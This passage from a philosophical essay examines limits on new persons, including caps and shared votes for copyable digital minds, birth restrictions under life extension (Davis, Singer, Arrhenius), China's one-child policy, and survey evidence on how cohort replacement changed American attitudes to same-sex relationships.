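These motives have different implications for a mind that is always happy and whose rights the state can fully protect. Metzinger would have no reason to ban it, and the blog's conditions would largely hold, but its copies could still outvote everyone else within three years. Only the wish to protect existing voters gives a reason to restrict such a mind, so only this motive has much to do with preserving values. A restriction based on it would also have no natural end date, because happy, well-treated copies would be just as numerous in 2050 or 2100.

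### What experts thought of a pause until 2040

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a February and March 2025 survey of 67 people about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The participants included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The remaining four claimed no specific expertise.

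One question was whether a moratorium until 2040 on creating digital minds would be good or bad. On a scale from 1 (definitely bad) to 7 (definitely good), the median of the 65 answers was 5, the mean was 5.1 and the most common answer was 6. Only eight people thought it would be bad.

This is mild support for an ideal version of the policy, since participants were told to ignore whether anyone could enforce it. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important.

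Supporters of a moratorium said it would give people time to study consciousness, design happier minds and build institutions. They thought little would be lost by waiting, because AI systems that are not conscious could still provide many benefits. A pause might also slow AI development in general and leave more time to make it safe. Some worried that a sudden increase in digital minds would leave both humans and digital minds short of energy, space and computing power. This is the same problem as in the basic income example, and is the closest any reported reason comes to the fear of being outnumbered. None of the reported reasons was about preserving existing values.

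Opponents thought a pause could make the eventual change more abrupt. If manufacturers kept building faster computers until 2040, the first digital minds could multiply without the hardware shortage that would slow them today. People would also have missed the chance to learn from a few early minds while mistakes were still small. Other participants feared that development would continue in secret or in countries that did not join, or that a temporary ban would become permanent and prevent much good.

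The survey gives some support to the idea that the number of digital minds could rise quickly. Assuming the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040, the median estimates suggest that digital minds could have as much total capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years. If each had the capacity of one human, a single mind would have to double about thirty times to reach that total, or once every two months. At that rate, its copies would outnumber ten billion voters in about five and a half years, roughly twice as long as in the earlier example.

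### Laws against legal personhood

A government can also keep digital minds from voting by refusing to recognise them as persons. In 2024 Utah passed House Bill 249, which forbids Utah government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for artificial intelligence, animals, plants, land and bodies of water. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would also declare that AI systems are not sentient.

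Such laws restrict rights rather than copying, so they would keep a trillion copies from voting without limiting the number of copies or what they could do to influence human voters. They also conflict with the principle that a mind's moral status does not depend on what it is made of. An exact upload of a citizen might lose its vote if a court classed it as artificial intelligence, even if it was the only copy and had no wish to make another.

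### The good lives that a cap would exclude

A cap may keep out beings whose lives would be far better than any human's. In an example from Shulman and Bostrom, the energy that supports one human for a month supports ten digital minds for a year. Reserving that energy for the human gives up ten years of life for one month. They add that, on many views that value creating good lives, failing to fill the future with such "super-beneficiaries" would be an existential catastrophe. Even if preventing a good life wrongs nobody, a cap could still prevent a great deal of good.

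The loss depends mostly on how long the cap lasts. Bostrom and Shulman observe that people who want the greatest total well-being do not mind when or where it occurs. If good lives could continue for a billion years, a cap that ended after a thousand would take up only a millionth of that time, while a permanent cap could exclude nearly all of those lives. The same reasoning allows for limits that vary by location, with few digital minds near Earth and many in distant galaxies.

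### The race to copy before a cap

Announcing a cap gives everyone a reason to copy themselves before it takes effect, just as closing the roll would in Yudkowsky's scheme. For example, a government might announce that in a year it will cap two factions, each with 1,000 digital minds, at whatever size they have reached. If one faction doubles every month and the other waits, the first will have about four million members and more than 99.9 per cent of the combined votes. If both double every month, their shares stay equal, but the total population grows 4,096-fold before the cap takes effect.

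The government could instead count only the minds that existed on the day of the announcement. Factions that expected this would start copying as soon as they heard a rumour. The extra minds would be persons by the time officials counted them, so the government could hardly delete them. It could deny them votes, as Bostrom and Shulman suggest for illegal copies, but neither these minds nor their makers would have broken any law.

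The shared vote works better because it removes the reward. If a mind with v votes becomes n minds, each holds v/n, and the total is

n × v/n = v.

If a parent and its copies share one vote, a faction of 1,000 has 1,000 votes however often its members copy themselves. The rule can take effect at any time, provided that it also applies to copies made earlier. A government could likewise divide one basic income payment among a parent and its copies. This would keep copying from draining the fund, but if the copies doubled every month, a trillion minds would be living on a single $10,000 income after forty months. The government would therefore also need to require a bond to stop anyone from creating copies with no means of support.

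Shared votes are much milder than a ban because they would limit growth without forbidding any new person. Persuasion could also still shift the balance of opinion. But a company that designs a new mind from scratch has no vote to share with it. If the state gives the newcomer a full vote, companies can manufacture voters, and if it gives none, the newcomer has no say.

Human children raise a similar problem. If they kept receiving full votes, a human population growing by 1 per cent a year would double its votes every 70 years, while the total held by digital minds stayed constant. To treat both groups alike, human parents would also have to divide their votes. High-fertility religious groups could then no longer gain political weight by having children, which is what defenders of constant shares would want. But once the parents had died, an only child would hold two votes, while each of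 ten siblings would hold a fifth of one.

The most serious objection to shared votes concerns legitimacy. If 17 billion copies share one vote, 10 billion humans can pass any law they like over a larger population that has almost no say. *Ten arguments for digital minds governance* argues that a government has no legitimate authority if it upholds the rights of only a small part of the population it rules. Copies might also rebel against a government they considered illegitimate, even if their values were entirely human. Shared votes are easier to defend while copies are few, so a society that adopted them might still want a bond or permits to limit their number.

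### Finding hidden copies

Any limit on the number of digital minds is hard to enforce, because a room of computers running many of them may look from outside like any other room of computers. Bostrom and Shulman think society will need to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house such minds, including privately owned machines. Society would also have reason to inspect this hardware because an owner could imprison, torture or kill a digital mind without anyone else noticing.

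They suggest that a digital inspector could make inspection less intrusive. It could examine everything on a computer, report only whether a crime was taking place, and then erase its memory of the visit. If its program were public, owners could check that it did nothing else. But the two philosophers expect that cryptography could make some activities easier to hide. An inspector also cannot examine a hidden computer, and a government that could force its inspectors into every machine would have much of the power that Caplan fears.

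Requiring copies to share a vote takes less surveillance than the other rules, because a hidden copy cannot vote until it registers, and officials could then compare it with minds already on the roll. The owner might disguise the copy by altering its memories or opinions, so officials would have to decide how different a mind must be to count as someone new. Unregistered copies could still work, earn money and pay for political campaigns.

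## A population that lives indefinitely and has no children

A permanent ban on new persons would need a treatment that stops ageing, which does not exist. But since the early 1990s, philosophers have debated drugs that would slow ageing. Longer lives would put more people on Earth at once, so they have also debated limiting births, mostly as a way to save food, energy and space. They rarely discuss how their proposals would change the balance of values between groups.

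### Davis's choice between long life and children

In ORBITER's *The Ethical Conundrum of Life Extension*, the philosopher John K. Davis supports life extension on the condition that anyone who takes the treatment accepts a limit on how many children they have. He calls this policy Forced Choice.

Davis and the demographer Shahin Davoudpour projected what would happen without a limit. They imagined a billion people who live to 150 on average and have 1.5 children per woman, the rate in many European countries today. At ordinary lifespans, a population with that birth rate shrinks, but this one triples in 125 years. With three children per woman, it never stops growing. The rate would have to fall to 0.5, or one child for every two women, to keep the increase to one third.

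A short sum gives nearly the same results. If each woman has c children, each generation is c/2 times as large as the one before. Start with a billion people who have not yet had children, and suppose that nobody dies. As long as c is below 2, the population can never exceed

1 / (1 − c/2) billion.

With 0.5 children per woman, the ceiling is 1.33 billion, which is Davis's increase of one third. With 1.5, the ceiling is four billion, and the first five generations add up to just over three billion. Davis says the population would then stay at three billion indefinitely, but this seems inconsistent with the arithmetic. Each new generation is a quarter smaller than the last, so the total should fall once the first generation dies at 150.

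People who never aged could therefore have some children without overfilling the planet. Unless the world is already full, crowding justifies a low birth rate but not a ban on births. Even in a full world, deaths would make room for some births. In a debate between the philosophers Wedgwood and Schroeder, Schroeder supposes that accidents kill one person in a thousand each year after ageing has ended, which gives an average life of a thousand years. With a population of eight billion, a replacement quota would then allow eight million births a year, compared with about 130 million now. Under a complete ban, half the population would be dead after about 690 years, and the last person would probably die after some 23,000. A permanent ban would thus lead to extinction even among people who do not age, unless they also prevented all fatal accidents.

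Davis defends Forced Choice with John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows a government to limit people's liberty to prevent harm to others. Overpopulation would harm people who could not afford the treatment or did not want it. He adds that those who take the treatment have in effect consented to the limit that comes with it. They might object that nobody should have forced them to choose, and that losing what they most want is itself a harm. Davis replies that if every frustrated wish counted as a harm, a government could not even forbid drunk driving. He also suggests that a person's right to medical help may extend only to a normal lifespan. If so, someone who has to give up children for a longer life loses nothing they had a right to.

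The argument from consent does not apply to a general ban, because a ban gives people no choice. And if people could refuse, the policy would speed up the selection that a population restriction is meant to stop. Suppose that 1 per cent of a country refuses the treatment on religious grounds and keeps growing by 2.5 per cent a year, the latest rate among the Amish, while the rest of the population lives on and stays the same size. This group would make up half the population after about 186 years, when most of the long-lived would still be alive.

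In an earlier article, Davis had reached a different result by counting years of life. Reason's *Radical Life Extension and the Problem of Malthusian Hells* describes his method, which weights each person's preference by the number of years at stake for them. He supposed that out of 100 people, 31 would want to have both the treatment and children. Another 19 would take the treatment and go without children, and 50 would refuse it in order to have them. The treatment adds 500 years to a life of 100, so the sums are:

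- Both: 31 × 500 = 15,500
- Treatment without children: 19 × 500 = 9,500
- Children without treatment: 50 × 100 = 5,000

Those who want no restriction win by 15,500 to 14,500, even though they are less than a third of the population and the result may be a badly overcrowded world. Davis's figures are guesses, and moving a single person from the first group to the second produces a tie. The method also gives long-lived people five times as much say as everyone else and gives the unborn no say.

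Neither calculation shows that a government could make people obey, and Davis leaves enforcement aside in the essay. *Life Extension and Overpopulation*, which he later wrote with Davoudpour, considers the objection that life extension is probably wrong because society would probably fail to impose the limits, but rejects that conclusion. *Is Concern With Overpopulation a Good Argument Against Radical Life Extension?* treats overpopulation as less of a worry, because fertility affects population size more than longevity does and industrialisation tends to lower fertility. But a voluntary decline would not keep each group's share fixed. The philosopher Nicholas Agar raises a different problem in his review of *New Methuselahs*, the 2018 book in which Davis sets out his case at length. He says Davis notes the possible bad consequences for society but downplays them.

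### Singer's drug

Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher, proposed a thought experiment in 1991 that counts against long lives with few births. In it, a drug slows ageing from middle age onward, so people live to about 150 instead of 75. They spend the extra years in the health of someone in their sixties or seventies today. These years are good, but slightly less so than the earlier ones because life has lost some of its freshness. Resources are limited, so only half as many people can be born over time.

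Births can be halved without making families smaller. The philosopher Russell Blackford, a critic of Singer on this subject, explains how in *Peter Singer on anti-aging research* (2013). If people live twice as long and have the same number of children at twice the age, generations follow one another half as often. Once the change has worked its way through, the population is the same size as before.

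Reason's account puts numbers on the comparison. Happiness is 5 out of 10 in the first 75 years and 4 in the next 75, so a long life averages 4.5. Take a period in which two billion people would be born without the drug and one billion with it:

- Without the drug: 5 × 75 × 2 billion = 750 billion
- With the drug: 4.5 × 150 × 1 billion = 675 billion

Each user of the drug gets 675 units of happiness over a lifetime, compared with 375 for each person without it. Yet total happiness is a tenth lower with the drug, and Singer concluded that nobody should develop it.

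The two populations contain the same number of people at any moment, so their totals differ only if average happiness per year differs. If life lasts L years and happiness in the later years stays at 4, the average is 4 + 75/L. For lives of a thousand years the average is 4.075, which makes the total about 18 per cent lower than without the drug. On Singer's assumptions, a population that never died and never had children would do worst of all. But if the later years were even slightly better than the early ones, the ranking would reverse. His argument doesn't show that each missing birth is a loss. In a full world the living already occupy every place, so on the total view a missing birth is a loss only if the new person would have been happier than the person occupying the place.

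Some evidence counts against Singer's assumption about happiness. Walker (2007), in *Superlongevity and utilitarianism*, argues that the later years of life are on average the happiest, and that the happiest people would be the most likely to take the drug. According to Blackford (2007), in *Double your life span*, happiness in the studies Walker uses follows a U-shaped curve, lowest in the late thirties or early forties. No one in those studies had lived to 150, so the curve is little evidence of how happy people would be after 100, and no evidence of how happy they would be after 900.

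A drug that slowed ageing from early adulthood would also look better than Singer's drug. In *Towards Longer Lives*, Wareham (2012) considers drugs that might imitate the effects of eating much less, which lengthens the lives of many laboratory animals. He compares two populations of a million people over 400 years and counts each year of declining health as half a healthy year. Without the drug, each person has 65 healthy years and 15 years of decline, equivalent to 72.5 healthy years, and five generations give a total of 362.5 million. With the drug, each person has 80 healthy years and 20 years of decline, equivalent to 90 healthy years, and four generations give a total of 360 million. The gap shrinks to less than 1 per cent, which Wareham thinks is too small to count against the drug.

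Blackford accepts Singer's facts but rejects his test. Everyone who takes the drug gains many extra years of happy life, and nobody is worse off than they would have been without it. In his summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET 2009), he says that a benevolent person wants the lives that come into being to go well and does not care about maximizing their number. In an example of his reported by Reason, a god chooses between a world of one billion people with a happiness of 6 out of 10 and a world of six billion with a happiness of 1.5. The larger world has 50% more total happiness, but Blackford expects a benevolent god to choose the smaller one.

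*More Kids, Please* (2010) questions whether the lives in Singer's example would be equally happy up to the age of 75. The post compares a life of 75 years with two children to a life of 150 years with one, and asks how having fewer children could make no difference to happiness. Blackford can reply that people who take the drug could still have two children, only later. Defenders of a ban on new persons cannot give that reply. For some people, being unable to have children would be a greater loss than a slight loss of freshness, and it would last as long as they lived.

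Singer became more favourable to research on ageing. In his Moscow Times column *Do We Really Want to Live to Be 1,000 Years?* (2012), he says one reason to prefer fewer, longer lives is that people who are born know what death takes from them, while people who never exist cannot know what they are missing. Blackford was unsure whether Singer had changed his mind or only wanted to start a debate.

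### Extending lives or starting new ones

In *Life Extension versus Replacement* (2008), the Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius compares two outcomes. In the first, replacement, five billion people live for 100 years and then another five billion live for 100 years. In the second, life extension, the first five billion live for 200 years and the others never exist. Every year of life is equally good in both outcomes, which removes the complications about health and freshness.

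The outcomes have equal total welfare, yet many people feel that extending lives is better. Arrhenius looks for a theory that would justify this feeling and finds that the two most promising ones fail.

One is critical-level utilitarianism, which John Broome defends. A new life improves the world only if its lifetime welfare exceeds some positive level k, so each person contributes their welfare u minus k:

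value = Σ (uᵢ − k).

If each good year counts as 1 and k is 20, replacement is worth 10 billion × (100 − 20), or 800 billion, and extension is worth 5 billion × (200 − 20), or 900 billion. On this theory, a given amount of welfare is worth more when fewer people share it, so the theory seems to support a population that lives indefinitely and has no children.

Arrhenius uses an example to show how high k has to be. Suppose a couple's child will live for 80 very good years if they have no other. If they have a second child, that one will live for 80 years and the first will die at 41. Most people would think the couple should not have the second child, but the theory agrees only if k is above 41 very good years. Adding a life of 40 very good years then makes the world worse. If k is 50, such a life counts as −10, and a life of torment with a welfare of −50 counts as −100. Adding eleven people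 with 40 very good years each would therefore be worse than adding one person in torment. Arrhenius considers this a decisive reason to reject the theory.

The other candidate, which he calls comparativism, counts total welfare but subtracts something whenever a person is worse off than they could have been. Someone who never exists is not worse off. In the original comparison, only the people who lose their second century have a complaint, so extending their lives is the better option on this view.

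Comparativism can favour many short lives over a few long ones, even though it counts the loss to existing people. Arrhenius imagines ten people with long lives worth 10 units each, for a total of 100. If they instead had short lives worth 1 unit each, alongside 200 new people whose lives were also worth 1, the total would be 210. Each of the original ten would lose 9 units, so comparativism subtracts 90, leaving 120. Since this is more than 100, on this theory the ten should give up nine tenths of their welfare. The same result follows for any number of newcomers above 180, and if losses are given more weight, a larger number will still be enough.

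A supporter of a ban could avoid this by giving the claims of existing people absolute priority. But Arrhenius shows that a single pinprick to one existing person would then outweigh any improvement in the lives of a vast future population. He sees no acceptable middle ground between this theory, which is too strong to believe, and one too weak to protect long lives.

MacLean (2024), in *Longevity*, sees no reason to think a society is better because the same amount of life is divided among fewer people. Masny (2025), in *Extension and replacement*, agrees that a fully compelling justification is hard to find, but offers a new account of when extension is better than replacement. The account is meant to apply to animals and humanity as a whole as well as to individual persons.

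Public opinion seems to favour longer lives up to a point. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes an unpublished survey of 198 people in Britain. Given a choice between two million people living for 100 years and 64 million living for 75, 69 per cent preferred the smaller population, although the larger one would live 24 times as many years in total. The preference weakened once lives reached about 150 years, and only 52 per cent chose the smaller population when its members lived for 200 years. Broome similarly doubts whether giving a 100-year-old another century is better than giving a century to someone new. People who favour long lives therefore may not want the same people to live forever at the expense of new ones.

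### Who loses if nobody is born

Three positions in population ethics lead to different judgments about a ban on new persons. The total view counts the absence of a possible good life as a loss, just as if a living person had missed out on the same welfare. Person-affecting views hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, so a person who is never born loses nothing. Many people also accept an asymmetry, under which it is wrong to create someone who will be miserable but there is no duty to create someone who will be happy.

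Suppose a hundred people who do not age will live for the next thousand years. If they ban new persons, each has a thousand good years, and each year is worth 1 unit. If they admit a hundred newcomers at the start, everyone has less room, and each person's year is worth 0.8 units.

| View | Ban | Newcomers admitted | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 100,000 | 160,000 | Admit them |
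| Person-affecting view | 100,000 | 80,000 | Ban |
| Comparativism | 100,000 | 140,000 | Admit them |
| Critical level of 700 | 30,000 | 20,000 | Ban |

On the person-affecting view, only the original hundred count, and they lose 200 units each. Comparativism subtracts their loss of 20,000 from the total of 160,000. It would support the ban only if each unit lost counted more than three times. A critical-level view supports the ban only if the level is above 600, which means that a person could enjoy nearly 600 good years and still make the world worse by existing.

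Even the person-affecting view gives a ban only limited support. If newcomers leave existing people no better or worse off, the two options are equally good on this view. But some existing people may want to be parents. If the hundred form fifty couples with two children each, and raising them adds more than 200 units to each parent's life, admitting the children is better for the people the ban was meant to protect. The view supports a ban only if newcomers would, on balance, make existing people worse off.

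The asymmetry looks more favourable to a ban, but only in its strict form. Suppose that the hundred newcomers take up no room, but two of them will have wretched lives worth −500 each. On the total view, the happiness of the other 98 outweighs this misery, so the newcomers should be created. On a strict asymmetry, the 1,000 units of misery count and the happiness has no weight, so creating them should be banned. But every large group of children includes some who will suffer terribly, so the same reasoning implies that people should stop having children today. Most people who accept the asymmetry reject this conclusion. They can say that happy lives may compensate for miserable ones without being a reason to create anybody, which makes having children permissible and removes the argument for a ban.

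A temporary ban raises what Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. Who exists depends on who conceives a child and when, so the people born after a century-long ban would be entirely different from those born without one. If the ban had left society rigid and joyless, the people born after it could not say that it had harmed them, because without it they would not exist. Many philosophers take this as evidence that an act can be wrong without being worse for any particular person. That conclusion would weaken the claim that a ban is harmless because it has no victims.

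Defenders of a ban can still say that existing people have claims which possible people lack. The living can suffer, feel disappointed and hold others to promises. Broome, as quoted by Arrhenius, argues that it can never be better for a person to live than never to have lived, because if she had never lived, there would have been no one for that to be worse for. This is a good reason not to sacrifice the living to fill the world with others, but a weaker reason to keep others out when letting them in would harm the living only slightly. Ord (2014), in *Overpopulation or Underpopulation?*, argues that debates about population often dwell on the drawbacks of growth and ignore its benefits, which include the additional lives themselves as well as the benefits to other people.

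Life extension also changes how long these claims last. In an ordinary population, the people who can say "we were here first" die within about a century, and any choice about later times concerns people who do not yet exist. Where nobody ages, the claim never expires, and the first arrivals could still make it after ten thousand years. Meanwhile, on the total view, the loss from the restriction grows with every year it lasts, as it does with a cap on digital minds.

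### Whether the state may decide

Many people would oppose a ban without calculating its effect on welfare, because they think a government should not decide who may have a child. In 1968 a United Nations conference in Tehran proclaimed that parents have a basic human right to decide freely and responsibly on the number and spacing of their children. A limit that leaves people some choice might be compatible with "responsibly", but a permanent ban would remove the choice entirely.

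The usual reply is that reproductive liberty, like any other, has limits. According to *Collective Reflective Equilibrium*, the bioethicist John Harris suggests that if the world became too crowded, limiting reproduction might be better than limiting lifespans. Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research on ageing, goes further, saying the right to go on living is as fundamental as any human right. Arrhenius finds it unsatisfactory simply to assume such a right, because the right depends on the controversial idea that failing to extend a life is no different from shortening it.

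Harris's and Davis's reasons for limiting births concern crowding, which harms people in ways that Mill would recognise. Supporters of a ban meant to preserve the balance of values must instead claim that parents wrong their neighbours by raising children who will share their beliefs, because this increases the number of people who hold them. Liberal societies do not usually treat this as an injury. They let people outnumber one another for the same reason they let people persuade one another, and they protect minorities with rights that do not depend on numbers. The claim is more plausible if those rights would fail against a large enough majority, but the remedy would then be to strengthen them before restricting anyone's family.

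China's birth limits show what enforcement can involve. During the 1970s the government urged people to marry later, wait longer between births and have fewer children. Around 1980 it began to restrict most couples to one child, though Wareham dates the first laws to 1978. From the mid-1980s many rural couples could have a second child if the first was a girl, and ethnic minorities had looser rules. Officials imposed heavy fines for unauthorised births and could dismiss parents from state jobs. In the harshest campaigns they forced women to have abortions and sterilisations. In 1983 alone doctors sterilised about 20 million people, most of them women. Some parents hid their children, who then had no papers and often no schooling. Many couples who wanted a son aborted daughters, and by the mid-2000s there were nearly 120 boys for every 100 girls at birth.

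China's government has claimed that its one-child policy prevented 400 million births. Critics point out that fertility had already fallen from nearly six children per woman in 1970 to below three by the end of the decade, before the policy began, and that it also fell steeply in neighbouring countries without such a policy. The government allowed two children from 2016 and three from 2021, but births went on falling. *Investments in health and mortality reduction to address population decline* gives a fertility rate of 1.16 and a United Nations projection that the population will shrink from 1,426 million in 2021 to 1,327 million in 2050. If the Chinese lived as long as the Japanese, the 2050 population would be 1,413 million. China changed course too late to prevent the decline, but it was able to change because its leaders had come to see the policy's costs and there were still young adults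 who could have children. A permanent ban, enforced by an authority designed never to reconsider, would have ruled out this change however plain the damage.

### Closing the door after one's own entry

Supporters of a ban on new persons would not exist if their great-grandparents had adopted one. It seems unfair for them to deny others the same chance to exist, particularly when their only qualification for living is that they came into existence earlier.

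Supporters can answer that a ban on births, unlike a closed border, turns away no existing person who wants to come in. Even if one accepts this, the ban is unfair among the living. A woman of twenty who wants children could never have any, while a man with four grown children gives up very little. She probably also had less influence over the decision. The youngest people alive when the ban began would remain the youngest forever, in a society where the old never retired from their posts or left anyone their property. A lottery for replacement births could ease the first complaint, and limits on tenure and wealth could ease the second, but each would bring back some of the change that a freeze is meant to prevent.

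Unequal access to the treatment would be even more serious. Singer notes that people in rich countries can already expect to live about 30 years longer than people in the poorest ones, and he reports de Grey's answer that an expensive treatment is likely to become cheap, as computers and AIDS drugs did. Under Forced Choice, poor people who had to wait for the treatment would lose many years of life but could still have children. Under a worldwide ban on having children, a people that waited a century for the treatment would die out before receiving it, and their languages, religions and customs would disappear with them. A ban that came into force before everyone could have the treatment would therefore destroy much of the diversity it was supposed to protect.

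### What newcomers bring

Hannah Arendt and Hans Jonas both thought that birth matters for reasons unrelated to population size. In *The Human Condition* (1958), Arendt used the word "natality" for the fact that people enter the world as newcomers and can therefore begin something unexpected. She considered this capacity the source of political action, since people who could only carry on existing processes would never start a movement or found a state.

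Jonas applied a similar idea to the abolition of death in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He reasoned that a finite world without death would also have to do without births, so its people would all be old and familiar to one another, with no young people or newcomers. He valued the way each child sees the world for the first time and asks about things that adults have long stopped noticing. He thought longer experience could not replace this, because each person can see the world for the first time only once.

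Later writers have raised the same worry about the movement to end ageing. *The irrationality of human confidence that an ageless existence would be better* quotes the sociologist Steve Fuller, who observes that breaks in the history of thought have often required new generations who lacked their elders' experience. People with unlimited time might keep pursuing their old aims and see no need to pass them on.

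The replies from defenders of long lives mostly assume that births continue. Wareham finds little evidence that older people innovate less, and adds that a society using his drug would have at least as many young people as before. He concedes in a note that a society that had to reduce births might lose some of that benefit. A society with no births would eventually lose all of it. Whether its members would keep changing their minds is partly a factual question, and studies of attitudes across generations can help answer it.

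A better reply draws on Arendt's own argument. She describes natality as a capacity to begin something new, which people keep throughout their lives and exercise whenever they act, so a person aged nine hundred could still do so. Life extension alone would not remove this capacity, but the value freeze would remove much of it, because people could then begin only what their fixed values already favoured.

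This reply cannot answer Jonas's objection, since he cared about new persons as well as new actions. A supporter of the ban may disagree with him about the worth of new persons. Jonas welcomed the fact that nobody can know beforehand what a newcomer will think, but this unpredictability also makes her a threat to a fixed balance of values. A replacement quota faces the same conflict. It would allow some children, but because their values would be settled in advance, they would bring very little of what Arendt and Jonas hoped for from them.

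## Attitudes to same-sex marriage and the part played by new generations

The physicist Max Planck thought that opponents of a new scientific truth rarely come to accept it, but eventually die and are replaced by a generation that grew up with it. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill draws on this view to suggest that moral progress may depend on new people.

If he is right, a ban on new persons would stabilise values almost by itself, but it would also end most moral progress. If adults readily change their minds, a ban would have less effect on either. American opinion on same-sex relationships is a good test of these possibilities because it changed enormously within the period that regular surveys cover.

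### Splitting a change of opinion in two

Suppose a hypothetical country has two generations of equal size. In a first survey, 20 per cent of the older generation and 40 per cent of the younger one accept same-sex relationships, so the national figure is 30 per cent. Thirty years later, the older generation has died and a new one of the same size has replaced it. Acceptance has risen to 50 per cent in the generation that was young and is 70 per cent in the new one, so the national figure is 60 per cent.

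People changing their minds account for 10 points of this rise, since the generation that answered both surveys went from 40 to 50 per cent. The other 20 points come from cohort replacement, because each generation is 20 points more accepting than the one before it. If nobody had died or been born, and the oldest people had also become 10 points more accepting, the national figure would have reached only 40 per cent.

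Real populations contain people born in every year, so the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh's method fits a straight line to all the answers:

acceptance = a + b × survey year + c × birth year.

The change within cohorts is then b times the number of years between the surveys, and the change due to cohort replacement is c times the rise in the average birth year.

Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, applied this method to 39,772 respondents to the General Social Survey between 1973 and 2018. Respondents counted as accepting if they said that sex between two adults of the same sex was "not wrong at all". The survey began asking about same-sex marriage only in the late 1980s, so the study did not use those answers. Acceptance rose from 11.8 to 58.3 per cent. With birth year held constant, it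 rose by 0.60 points a year, or about 27 points over 45 years. Each later year of birth added 0.42 points, and the average birth year rose by about 41 years, which gives another 17 points.

| Period | Total change (points) | Change within cohorts | Cohort replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | +3.5 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +16.9 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +26.6 | +21.0 | +8.2 |
| Whole period | +47.0 | +27.2 | +17.4 |

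Over the whole period, change within cohorts accounts for 58 per cent of the rise and cohort replacement for 37 per cent. The two shares do not add up to exactly 100 per cent because a straight line only approximates the data. When Kranjac and Wagmiller used all four possible answers instead of reducing them to two, the shares were 52 and 45 per cent. The sociologist Dawn Baunach had earlier found that cohort replacement explained about a third of the change in opinion on same-sex marriage itself between 1988 and 2006.

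If Americans had stopped dying and having children in 1973 but had still changed their minds at the measured rate, about 39 per cent of them would have accepted same-sex relationships in 2018, instead of 58 per cent. A population restriction would therefore have slowed the change considerably without coming close to stopping it. A government would also have needed a value freeze to hold opinion at its 1973 level. Whether someone counts the 19-point difference as a harm or a benefit of the restriction depends on whether they see the change as moral progress or value drift.

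Before 1991, by contrast, only newcomers raised acceptance, while people who were already adults became slightly less accepting. On the same assumption, without births or deaths, acceptance would have fallen from about 12 to 7 per cent by 1991. New people may matter most while a moral view is still unpopular, although one case is weak evidence for a general rule.

The method can't isolate the effects of ageing, because a person's age is always the survey year minus their birth year. Kranjac and Wagmiller acknowledge that both of their estimates include some effect of growing older. This matters for a population that doesn't age. A treatment against ageing might have prevented adults from becoming less accepting before 1991 if growing older was the cause, but not if they were reacting to events such as the AIDS epidemic.

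Some of the change that new generations brought may also have had little to do with their being new. When the two sociologists adjusted for education, religious attendance, political views and a few other characteristics, the estimate for cohort replacement fell by 46 per cent, while the estimate for change within cohorts hardly moved. Later generations had more schooling, for example, and a society without births could still send its adults to university.

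### Most opinions change less

Rosenfeld (2017), in *Moving a Mountain*, observes that most core social and political attitudes stay stable through adult life and that attitudes to same-sex marriage changed unusually fast. The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do* gives a more typical example. In 1972, 42 per cent of Americans wanted to ban communist books from public libraries. Support ranged from 55 per cent among people aged 45 or over to 25 per cent among those aged 26 or under. By 2019, only a quarter of Americans favoured a ban, yet opinion within each of these birth cohorts had barely changed. Without births and deaths, support would presumably still have been around 42 per cent.

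Comparing the same age group in different years can make people seem more changeable than they are. According to *Changing Attitudes Toward Same Sex Marriage* (2021), support for same-sex marriage among Americans aged 18 to 34 rose from 47 per cent in 2006 to 71 per cent in 2014. But about half of the 2014 group were under 18 in 2006. To find out who changed their minds, researchers have to question the same people repeatedly.

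Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used General Social Survey panels that interviewed the same adults three times over four years, between 2006 and 2014. They examined 183 measures of attitudes and behaviour. If a woman answers yes in the first interview and no in the second, she may have changed her mind, in which case she will probably say no again in the third. She may also have misheard the question or been in an odd mood, and then she is as likely to go back to yes. The two sociologists fitted this equation to each measure:

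third answer = a + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer].

When φ is 0.5, the first and second answers predict the third equally well, so there is no sign of lasting change. The closer φ is to 1, the stronger the evidence that some people changed permanently. β measures how predictable people's answers are overall.

One question was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews. If none had changed their minds, about 129 would still have repeated the new answer in the third by chance. In fact 147 did, so about 18 people, under 1 per cent of the sample, showed signs of lasting change.

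Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change on 75 measures, about 40 per cent of the total. On most measures fewer than 1 per cent of people showed lasting change, and the share never exceeded 5 per cent. Most people seem to have settled their views on gender, family and race by the age of 18. Support for legalising marijuana rose quickly, as support for same-sex marriage did, but mainly because younger generations replaced older ones, so we can't tell how a change in public opinion came about from its speed.

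All six questions about gay rights were exceptions. Kiley and Vaisey note that the subject was constantly in the news and that leading politicians, including Barack Obama, had endorsed same-sex marriage. Knowing gay people probably helped too. In a 2013 poll described in The Society Pages' *Same Sex, Different Attitudes*, about a third of the people who had changed their minds said it was because they knew someone gay. This figure may exaggerate the effect, because gay people may be more open with acquaintances who already seem sympathetic, as *Changing Attitudes Toward Same Sex Marriage* notes.

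Kiley and Vaisey think only a few opinions can change this way at any one time, because public attention is limited. An ageless population would have centuries to reconsider the others, provided that somebody raised them. It might also reverse earlier changes. Downey reports in *Sexual morality* that American opposition to same-sex relations has risen a little since 2020, after falling by almost 50 points in 30 years.

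### How settled adults really are

Young adults changed more than older ones on some questions, but the pattern was weaker than Planck's remark suggests. Of the 108 measures with some lasting change, only 22 showed a consistent difference by age. Younger people changed more on 14 of these, and on a few, such as whether most people can be trusted, people over 30 showed no lasting change. Older people changed more on the other eight, including whether elderly parents should live with their children.

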